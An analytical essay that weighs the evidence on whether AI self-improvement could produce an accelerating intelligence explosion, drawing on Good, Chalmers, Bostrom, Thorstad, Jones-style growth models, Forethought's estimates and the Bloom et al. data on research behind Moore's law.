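# Evidence on whether machine intelligence can keep growing at an accelerating rate: research productivity, Moore's law and bottlenecks

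## The claim that machine intelligence will grow ever faster

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they exceed human beings by orders of magnitude. Many writers call this process an intelligence explosion. The idea dates from the 1960s, and some philosophers and computer scientists have defended it ever since. It motivated much of the early worry that AI might destroy humanity, because people would have little time to react to a machine that surpassed them within months.

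Critics have usually doubted either that machines can have general intelligence or that they will reach the human level soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, instead grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes how fast they would improve from there. There is a good deal of evidence on this question: records of how much research it took to improve chips, crops and drugs, and of how long fast growth has lasted elsewhere.

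### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

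This reasoning implies that machine intelligence will keep rising but doesn't show how fast. Even if every machine designs a better successor, the improvements might be small or far apart, or might shrink so fast that they add up to very little.

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He imagined a sequence of machines, each designing the next, and assumed that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he called the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, if people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A first gain of 10% might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation,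 then 2.5%, and so on, so that the total gain never passes about 21%.

His version requires proportionality to hold only for the number of generations it takes to reach superintelligence, which he describes as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows decades for each step upward from human-level AI, and he sets aside cases in which a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next machine prevents progress.

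Chalmers distinguished this from what he called a speed explosion. Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of a designer's working time. If the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would end the process before then, but the example shows that gains of a fixed size per generation can still accelerate in calendar time if the generations get shorter.

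Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, turned the idea into a ratio in a 2014 book on superintelligence:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. While people do most of the work, optimization power can grow only as fast as they hire staff and buy computers. Bostrom expects a "crossover" after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that each gain in intelligence also increases optimization power. He concludes that going from human-level intelligence to superintelligence would probably take months or years, or even minutes to days, though he does not rule out decades or centuries.

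*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists the assumptions needed to get from the ratio to that conclusion. The two most important are that crossover comes soon, or progress is already explosive before it, and that recalcitrance does not rise much after crossover. The notes use Google to show how weak a feedback loop can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Such a loop has little effect until a product does a large share of its maker's work.

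### Kinds of growth, and the word "sustained"

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. The French AI safety centre CeSIA illustrates this with abilities that double in a year, then in a month, then in a week, then in a day. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

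The differences are enormous. The two exponential figures and the hyperbolic one below come from Thorstad.

| Kind of growth | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Linear, adding the starting amount once a year | 999 years |
| Exponential, at 2% a year | about 350 years |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Hyperbolic, in Bostrom's model | 17.9 months |
| Logistic | never, if the ceiling is lower than that |

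In Bostrom's model, the first doubling after crossover takes 7.5 months, the next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the curve reaches infinity at month 18. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and expected physical limits to interrupt the growth.

Some authors count exponential growth as accelerating because the amount added each year rises. This section uses a stricter sense, in which growth accelerates only if the percentage growth rate rises. The definition affects which predictions require acceleration. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of Thorstad's paper, Riley Harris takes it as characteristic of the hypothesis that AI needs years or months at most to become many times more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Chalmers allows decades. A quantity that doubles every two years grows a hundredfold in a little over 13 years with no acceleration in the stricter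 sense, so steady exponential growth could produce most of what Chalmers predicts, but not what Bostrom's model describes.

Chalmers points out that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one equal step. He suggests either using only scales that fit ordinary judgments of intelligence or replacing intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming, that helps to produce more of itself. The second option seems better because people can measure programming ability.

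The hard part of the hypothesis is the claim that the acceleration lasts. Fast growth over a short period is common and is weak evidence about what follows. For example, when a quantity on a logistic curve grows from a thousandth of its ceiling to a hundredth, its percentage growth rate falls by less than 1%, too little to detect in any real data set. An observer at that point could fit an exponential curve almost perfectly and be badly wrong about the future, much as forecasters once were about world population. Defenders of the hypothesis therefore have to show why growth would stay fast while intelligence rises through several orders of magnitude. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) accordingly ask both whether AI progress will accelerate and how far it could go before it hit effective physical limits.

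### The burden of proof

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow ever faster. The claim is extraordinary, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single bottleneck, a step that nobody can speed up, is enough to slow the whole process. Physical limits, from the supply of energy to the size of atoms, block one way of improving after another. Finally, intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power used to produce it.

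The last four are claims about how the world works, which evidence can confirm or refute. The first is about the hypothesis's prior probability, which is how likely it is before one looks at the particular evidence for it. Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is implausible, meaning that its prior probability is low. The prior can matter more than the evidence. For example, a finding might be twenty times as likely to turn up if the singularity hypothesis is true as if it is false. After seeing that finding, someone who began by giving the hypothesis one chance in a thousand should give it about 2%, while someone who began at one in ten should give it about 69%.

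The argument therefore depends on whether the prior really is low. Thorstad puts no number on it and relies on how unusual the growth rates are. The natural way to make that precise is with a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome among comparable cases, known as the reference class. A homeowner who wonders whether a new kitchen will be ready on time can study the builder's schedule, or can use the base rate by looking at how often kitchens are ready on time. People disagree about which reference class to use, since all building work, all kitchens and all kitchens by this builder may have different base rates.

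The prior for machine intelligence depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. If the class is all technologies, it is large and contains no known case of a thousandfold improvement in 18 months at an ever-rising rate, which is a strong reason for a low prior. If the class is technologies that do the research on their own improvement, there are hardly any past cases, so it gives no useful base rate. A defender of the hypothesis will say that the second class is the relevant one because the hypothesis is about self-improvement. A sceptic can answer that people have announced exceptions to ordinary growth many times before, and that such claims have a poor record.

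Neither class seems clearly right, but the burden of proof depends on the version of the claim. It is heavy for a thousandfold gain in a year and a half and much lighter for Chalmers's version, because computer hardware has improved exponentially for decades and because, as Chalmers remarks, it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest intelligence possible.

Thorstad's reasons may also overlap. If the prior is low because growth processes usually run into diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits, then his first reason already contains much of the second, third and fourth. A reader who lowers the odds for the general pattern, and then again for each of its causes, counts the same evidence twice.

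### Thorstad's replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers briefly defended the proportionality thesis with an example of how a small difference in designers' ability can make a large difference in what they design. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

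Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of a field. Early in the history of computing the easy discoveries were still there to make, and sceptics accept that returns can be high at such a moment. They deny that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement, and one early data point is no evidence either way, because it fits all the curves in the table equally well. Thorstad adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still could not have designed a computer, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all.

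The objection succeeds in removing a support for the thesis, but it does not show that the thesis is false. Chalmers had already conceded much of the point. In a later article, also called *The Singularity*, which answers 26 commentaries on the first, he named proportionality as the key issue, expressed mild disappointment that no commentator had focused on it, and admitted that he had no knockdown argument that far-greater-than-human intelligence is possible. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who said that if we could train a superteacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects such an explosion, and Chalmers thinks the likely reason is that proportionality fails for teaching, perhaps because pupils' brains have a fixed capacity. Examples like Turing's cannot settle whether it also fails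 for AI.

Records of research provide better evidence, and economists analyze them using two measures. Research effort is the quantity of research that goes into a technology. Economists usually calculate it by dividing a field's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers and keeps pay rises from counting as extra work. Research productivity is the technology's percentage growth divided by that effort. For example, suppose a new runner trains five hours a week and becomes 10% faster in a year, a gain of 2% for each weekly hour. If the same runner later trains ten hours a week and becomes 2% faster in a year, the gain is 0.2% for each weekly hour. The runner is still improving, but the productivity of training has fallen tenfold.

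These measures help in assessing Bostrom's argument, which gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into them: people could refine the first computer emulation of a human brain, give an AI more to read, or run it on more hardware, any of which might bring quick gains without bringing an explosion. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader similarly argued that developers would probably have used up such easy gains on the way to human-level AI. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might be enough, and that a system's general reasoning might suddenly overtake its specialised skills. Thorstad thinks these two only restate the hope they are supposed to justify.

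The 17.9 months come from the remaining argument, which is based on history. If recalcitrance stays constant and a system does all its own research, intelligence grows only exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. He appealed to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that a computer with twice the transistors is not twice as intelligent.

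The second half of this reply is stronger than the first. Recalcitrance is effort per unit of improvement, but the eighteenfold figure is effort per doubling, and a doubling in 2014 added roughly three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. Effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000, so hardware recalcitrance dropped steeply, though not quite as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad concludes that on the corrected history Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth, but the chip figures alone do not support that conclusion. Bostrom's assumption is equivalent to constant research productivity, and in chips productivity fell. Growth could still accelerate if smarter machines add research effort faster than productivity declines.

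## When a feedback loop overcomes diminishing returns

When machines take over the research that improves them, each improvement uses up some of the easy ideas, which lowers research productivity, but it also increases the amount of research the machines can do. Growth speeds up if the second effect is larger and slows down if the first is. Economists have a standard equation for the first effect, and adding the second takes one line of algebra.

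### Why steady growth needs more and more researchers

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model of growth in which research productivity is constant. A fixed number of researchers then raises the level of technology by the same percentage every year, and twice as many researchers raise it by twice that percentage. The economist Dombi calls this second implication "empirically uncomfortable". Rich countries have employed ever more researchers without growing ever faster.

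Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the prediction is inconsistent with the record of industrialized economies, and changed Romer's model to fit that record. In the notation of the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the new equation is:

Increase in A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and L is research effort. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much of an increase in effort turns into faster progress. It is at most 1, and usually less, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. At λ = 0.5, for example, doubling the effort makes progress only about 41% faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find, net of the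 better tools that past discoveries give researchers. It is above 0 when the harder ideas outweigh the better tools.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

Romer's model is the case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. If β is above 0 and research effort stays fixed, the growth rate falls as the technology improves, because A^β rises while L^λ stays constant. Each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. At β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, which is linear growth. In this equation the technology still improves without limit, but more slowly than exponentially.

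Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires research effort to keep growing. The technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. This ratio is the return to research, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. If effort grows by 6% a year and r is 0.5, the technology grows by 3% a year. Jones therefore concluded that long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth, since only a growing population can keep supplying more researchers.

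A record of steady growth is enough to work out the ratio r, but not λ and β separately. In the example just given, λ might be 1 and β 2, so that ideas get harder to find very quickly. Or λ might be 0.5 and β 1, so that ideas get harder to find more slowly but researchers waste much of their effort on duplication. The ratio is enough to work out what happens when AI does the research.

### When AI does the research

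Suppose that AI systems can do every part of AI research as well as people can, and let A stand for software efficiency. If A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computation, so the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Ord substitutes C × A for L in Jones's equation, which gives:

Increase in A per unit of time = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

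Growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, C is constant, so whether growth accelerates depends on the exponent λ − β. As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if the two are equal, which makes growth exponential, and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ divided by β, growth accelerates exactly when r is above 1.

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, so falling research productivity alone does not rule out acceleration. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

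| β | r | Fall in research productivity over ten doublings | Time with fixed research effort | Time when AI does the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | none | 10 years | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32-fold | 75 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | about 1,000-fold | about 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | about 33,000-fold | about 18,000 years | 75 years |

The first row assumes Romer's constant research productivity. Adding AI researchers then produces the speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which every doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord credits an early version of that model to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. The second row shows that an explosion does not need constant productivity. At β = 0.5, the tenth doubling takes only 16 days, and the curve would reach infinity after about 3.4 years. In the last row, AI researchers cut the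 time from 18,000 years to 75, but each doubling still takes about 41% longer than the one before.

Past growth rates can test the condition. As Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, the standard model predicts an explosion if the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. For example, if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year while research effort doubled, r would be about 1.6. The condition can hold even when research productivity is falling. In the case of Moore's law, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which implies an r of about 5.

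The threshold of 1 applies only once AI does all the research. While people still do most of it, doubling software efficiency raises total research effort by much less than a factor of two. If human and AI work were interchangeable, and the numbers of people and chips were fixed, growth would begin to accelerate when AI supplied more than 1/r of the total effort, which is half at r = 2 and four-fifths at r = 1.25. This gives a more precise meaning to Bostrom's crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. The crossover comes later the closer r is to 1, and if r is below 1, it never comes.

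*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why other technologies with feedback loops have not grown explosively. For example, better computer chips power better tools for designing chips, but people still did much of the design work, and the chips supplied too small a share of the effort for the loop to sustain itself.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply similar reasoning to current AI. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% and think it is rising.

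A feedback loop may also be stronger across a whole industry than inside any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the balance between feedback and rising difficulty as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. When companies share improvements, the industry's number can exceed 1 even if every company's own number is below 1, so data from a single company could make the loop look weaker than it is.

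### Thorstad's argument that diminishing returns compound

Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also face the problem of ideas getting harder to find, because it comes from the subject of the research rather than from the researchers. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish caught are near the surface and easily fooled, the later ones are deeper and more cautious, and a new fisherman does not change what is left in the pond. He allows a partial exception, because some of the decline in human research productivity comes from the difficulty of mastering a growing stock of knowledge, and AI systems are very good at mastering it.

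This seems right, and the equations above already assume it, because they use the same β for human and AI researchers. But the other exponent, λ, could change when AI takes over the research, because duplication depends on how researchers organize their work. A thousand copies of one system might share their results instantly and waste less effort than people do, or they might all have the same idea at the same time. Historical values of r, which come from human researchers, could therefore be too high or too low for AI.

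Thorstad then argues, correctly, that even a small rate of diminishing returns becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. At β = 0.5, research productivity falls by about 29% with each doubling, and after ten doublings it has fallen 32-fold. It would therefore be a serious mistake to expect the returns to the first round of self-improvement to last through the tenth.

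However, research effort compounds too. Over the same ten doublings, the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run rises 1,024-fold. Productivity falls only 32-fold, so growth becomes 32 times as fast as it was at the start. If β is 1.5 instead, productivity falls about 33,000-fold, and growth falls to 1/32 of its starting rate. Compounding magnifies whichever effect is larger, so we can't use it to determine which one that is.

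In a footnote, Thorstad says that his claim concerns how much improvement a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research AI systems might supply. That makes the claim easier to defend, but falling productivity slows growth only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. The fact that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't establish this by itself, though Thorstad's other reasons for doubt, such as bottlenecks and physical limits, might.

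His argument does refute a simple version of the case for an explosion, in which fully automating research is enough to make progress accelerate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even when research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues give Good as an example of this simple version, quoting his sentence that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

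### Whether the return to research stays above 1

A better argument for the sceptic is that r may not stay constant. The singularity hypothesis requires acceleration to last, so r has to stay above 1 for many doublings. Even people who think an explosion is likely expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as the technology approaches physical limits.

Suppose that β is 0.5 for the first five doublings and then jumps to 1.5, with λ still at 1. The first five doublings take 2.8 years, by which time growth is more than five times as fast as at the start. Growth then slows and returns to its initial rate by the end of the tenth doubling. All ten doublings take 5.6 years, compared with 10 years under steady exponential growth. The acceleration is temporary, as the sceptic predicted, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in less than six years.

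Measuring r today therefore gives only limited evidence about where the process will end. Ord shows that whether growth reaches infinity at a finite date depends on the whole future path of returns. No measurement over a limited stretch can settle this, because faster growth in another stretch can make up for slow growth in that one. Ord still counts a measured return above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and one below it as some evidence against, but also recommends looking at how returns have been changing.

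Jones's equation may also mislead because its fixed exponents make any acceleration hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a slightly different equation in which the increase in A is proportional to A times its logarithm. This could happen if the amount of new research rose with the number of AI researchers, and each researcher also became a little more productive as the community grew. Growth would then accelerate forever without A reaching infinity at any date. Rising percentage growth rates in real data would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but not of a hyperbola such as Bostrom's.

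Near the threshold, small errors in the estimates greatly change the predicted dates. In the example with λ = 1 and a first doubling of one year, the curve reaches infinity after about 3.4 years if β is 0.5, about 15 years if β is 0.9, and about 145 years if β is 0.99, and it never does if β is 1. An estimate of r that could be off by 10% in either direction is almost useless for predicting dates if the true value is 1.05, though it is good enough if the true value is 3.

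### More researchers or better ones

The calculation so far treats a doubling of software efficiency as a doubling of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this kind of model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, because a large group of students could run many experiments but might never think of the right one.

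The paper therefore separates two ways AI progress feeds back into research. One is efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do. Improving it is like adding researchers. The other is capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If an AI writes code well but cannot choose a promising research question, running more copies of it will not get the whole job done.

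This objection could make an explosion harder or easier. If research depends on talent that extra copies do not provide, effort grows more slowly than efficiency, and an r slightly above 1 is not enough for an explosion. But better software usually makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run, which could make effort grow faster than efficiency. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound because AI researchers could work on intelligence instead whenever that helped more.

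Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that covers both possibilities. Growth in efficiency accelerates if this product is greater than 1:

r × (doublings of research effort that come from one doubling of software efficiency)

If r is 1.5 but each doubling of efficiency adds only 0.6 doublings of effort, the product is 0.9 and growth slows. If each doubling of efficiency adds 1.2 doublings of effort, growth accelerates even with an r of 0.9, because the product is 1.08. The amount of effort each doubling adds is much harder to measure than r, because there is no long record of AI systems doing research.

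Another gap between this model and the singularity hypothesis is that the model describes accelerating efficiency, while the hypothesis is about intelligence. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current AI systems good at everything, because much of their recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work requires. The narrow abilities might accelerate without the broad ones. A return above 1 in software would therefore support a software intelligence explosion, but it would not show how far general intelligence would rise.

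### Several technologies and an economy that pays for them

AI depends on other technologies besides software. Better chips also allow more AI researchers to run, and AI can help design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a general model with several research sectors, in which progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive. The model is a version of Jones's, so ideas get harder to find.

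Two technologies can sustain accelerating growth together even when neither could alone. Suppose that r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, and that AI does all the research in both. If the quantity of AI research doubles, software efficiency rises by 0.7 doublings and chip quality by 0.5. Both increase the amount of AI research that a given number of chips can support. Together they add 1.2 doublings, which is more than the original doubling, so growth accelerates.

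The model also contains an economic loop. More capable AI raises output, part of the extra output pays for more research, and the research makes AI more capable. This can happen across a whole economy or inside one company, as when an AI developer spends its revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on the model, describe three routes by which progress feeds back:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
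- Higher output pays for more data and more chips to train on, which raises capability directly.
- Higher output pays for the chips on which AI researchers run and carry out experiments.

In their version, growth accelerates if the strengths of the three routes add up to more than 1, assuming that stocks of chips and data grow in proportion to output. If AI did not raise output, only the first route would remain.

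With many sectors, there are too many routes to add up one at a time, so Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Applying the condition requires a table of how strongly each technology or stock of equipment speeds up the growth of every other. A single number calculated from the table, its dominant eigenvalue, measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates if it exceeds 1.

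In their simulation, with software research fully automated and only 5% automation in the other sectors, growth reaches a mathematical singularity, where the curve goes to infinity, within six years. The low 5% figure suggests that growth could explode before robots take over most of the economy.

The six-year estimate depends on several assumptions. The simulation assumes complete automation of software research, which is the hardest step, so it does not predict when an explosion would begin. Davidson and colleagues call it a simple simulation and set its parameters from recent trends in AI progress, which may not continue when AI is far more advanced. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks only if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. As the example with β close to 1 showed, a modest change in returns can also move the date by decades. The simulation is good evidence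 that a rapid explosion is compatible with diminishing returns, but weak evidence about the date.

### How likely each loop is to accelerate

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough odds for three feedback loops in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The note is based on then-forthcoming mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists behind the six-year simulation. The last column gives the odds for each loop combined with the loops in the rows above it.

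| Loop | What AI would do | Odds of acceleration alone | Odds in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training methods and synthetic data | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Do the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | Build chips and chip factories, with robots | about 80% | about 90% |

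Forethought puts r at about 1 or slightly higher for software and comfortably above 1 for chip technology. The argument about production relies less on historical data. If robots can build both chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives an r of about 1. Better robot designs push r higher. Scarce raw materials could push it lower, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

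The odds of acceleration rise when the loops are combined because their values of r add up, as in the example with two sectors. Forethought puts the odds at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. If the loops were independent, the odds would be higher, since the chance that at least one would accelerate alone would already be about 83% for the first two and about 97% for all three. Forethought's estimates are lower because the same problem could weaken several loops at once. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence did little to help research.

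These figures are informed guesses, and Forethought describes its note as rough work in which it has limited confidence. They apply only if AI has already automated the relevant work and people do nothing to slow it down, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. They also don't measure speed. Production has the best odds of accelerating, but building factories takes far longer than changing software, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Production is therefore unlikely to produce the explosion within months that Bostrom thought probable. The software loop could move that fast, but it has only about an even chance of accelerating.

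## Research productivity behind Moore's law

Economists have more than forty years of data on chip research and its results, far more than they have for AI software. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared the growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the amount of research behind it. This is the same Jones whose growth equation appears in the previous section.

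Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold rise in the research needed for each doubling comes from this study. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) derive a return to research of 5 from the same data, far above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

Moore's law is a trend, not a law of nature, in which the number of transistors (the tiny switches that carry out a chip's calculations) on a chip doubles every two years. Chip makers have often treated this doubling as a target and planned their research to meet it, which raises the question of how much research it took.

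### How the study measured progress and research

Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption in Romer's model that research productivity is constant. They measured progress by the growth rate of transistor counts on computers' central processors since 1971. A doubling every two years is about 41% growth from one year to the next, or 35% a year with continuous compounding, the figure the paper uses. They treated this rate as constant up to 2014. The counts lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and any recent slowdown would only strengthen the conclusion that progress was getting harder.

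Bloom and colleagues began measuring research with the budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. Some of these companies, such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, also did a great deal of unrelated research, so they used US patents to estimate the share of each company's research that concerned chips. Every patent carries a code for its technology, and H01L is the code for semiconductors. If 30% of a company's patents had that code, they could count 30% of its research budget.

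The narrow measure applies the patent share to every company's research. The broad measure applies it only to conglomerates, and counts all the research of specialised chip companies such as Intel. The two measures differ greatly for Intel, because semiconductors made up 75% of its patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010.

Finally, they divided total spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college to get the effective number of researchers. In principle, this also adjusts for talent. If companies run out of brilliant engineers and hire less able ones at lower pay, spending rises by less than headcount.

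### An eighteenfold increase in research

Research effort rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. Because transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have been growing eighteen times as fast by 2014, doubling every six weeks.

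The result holds for every way of counting research that Bloom and colleagues tried, although its size varies a lot. The last column of the table adds the return to research, r, which is the number of doublings in transistor counts over the 43 years (21.5) divided by the number of doublings in research effort (about 4.2 in the baseline).

| Research counted | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | Annual fall in research productivity | r |
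|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.2 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

The measures with less weight on conglomerates also halve the weight of some newer companies that focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars. Research effort grows faster in these measures, which means that the companies given less weight, as a group, did a larger share of the research in 1971 than in 2014. The last two rows are a poor guide to the whole field because they mostly reflect the rise of Intel, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

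Leaving out other companies' early research can greatly inflate the estimated growth in research effort. In an earlier draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that effort had increased 78-fold, with alternative estimates from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. They had left out AT&T, IBM and other large companies whose chip research they had not yet managed to separate from those companies' other research. Intel's share of the 1971 total was 2.7% in the draft and 0.4% in the later version, so the draft had missed most of the 1971 research. The correction cut the estimated increase by more than three-quarters, but it changed r only from 3.4 to 5.2, because r depends on the number of times effort doubled.

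The choice of wage matters less. In the *Online Appendix* (2019) to the paper, Bloom and colleagues tried a wage that grew one percentage point faster each year, in case the average graduate had become less able as more people went to college. They also tried dividing research spending by output per person instead of by wages. With these alternatives, research productivity fell by 5.8% or 5.6% a year instead of 6.8%, which would put r at about 6.

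### Why the same data support both sides

Bloom and colleagues use the same figures to calculate β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Assuming that λ is 1, they divide the annual fall in research productivity (6.8%) by the annual growth of the technology (35%) to get a β of about 0.2. Since r is λ divided by β, r is about 5. They also tried a λ of 0.75, which reduces the annual fall in research productivity to 5.1% and β to about 0.15, but r is still about 5.

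Research productivity fell far despite a low β because transistor counts doubled so many times. At a β of 0.2, productivity falls by only about 13% with each doubling, but over the industry's 21 doublings this compounds to a fall of about eighteenfold. Bloom and colleagues explain that productivity fell quickly because strong demand for better computers led companies to keep expanding their research, which used up the easier ideas sooner. In the economy as a whole, progress has been much slower and β is above 3.

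If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, Jones's equation (with λ at 1 and β at 0.2) implies that transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. Growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year. Thorstad is therefore right that the industry sustained Moore's law only by adding researchers.

Putting three million times as many transistors on a chip took only 18 times as much research. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the amount of research could have grown much faster than its difficulty.

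Over the period of the study, research effort took about ten years to double, and transistor counts doubled five times in those ten years. An r of 5 therefore doesn't mean that a company could double its staff overnight and promptly get five doublings.

### Whether the study counts the right research

Critics of the chip study mostly argue that it overstates the growth in research. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), make four adjustments that together would reverse its result:

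- Counting only semiconductor research at every company reduces the increase from 18-fold to 8-fold. This is the narrow measure in the original paper.
- Semiconductors now have many other uses, such as solar cells and sensors. If half of the research in 2014 was for those uses, the increase is 4-fold.
- The most gifted engineers may have moved to software. If the typical chip researcher slipped from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, and this cut the number of ideas per person to a quarter, effective research did not increase at all.
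- Large companies may have become slower and more bureaucratic as they aged. If this made it twice as hard to turn ideas into products, ideas became easier to find.

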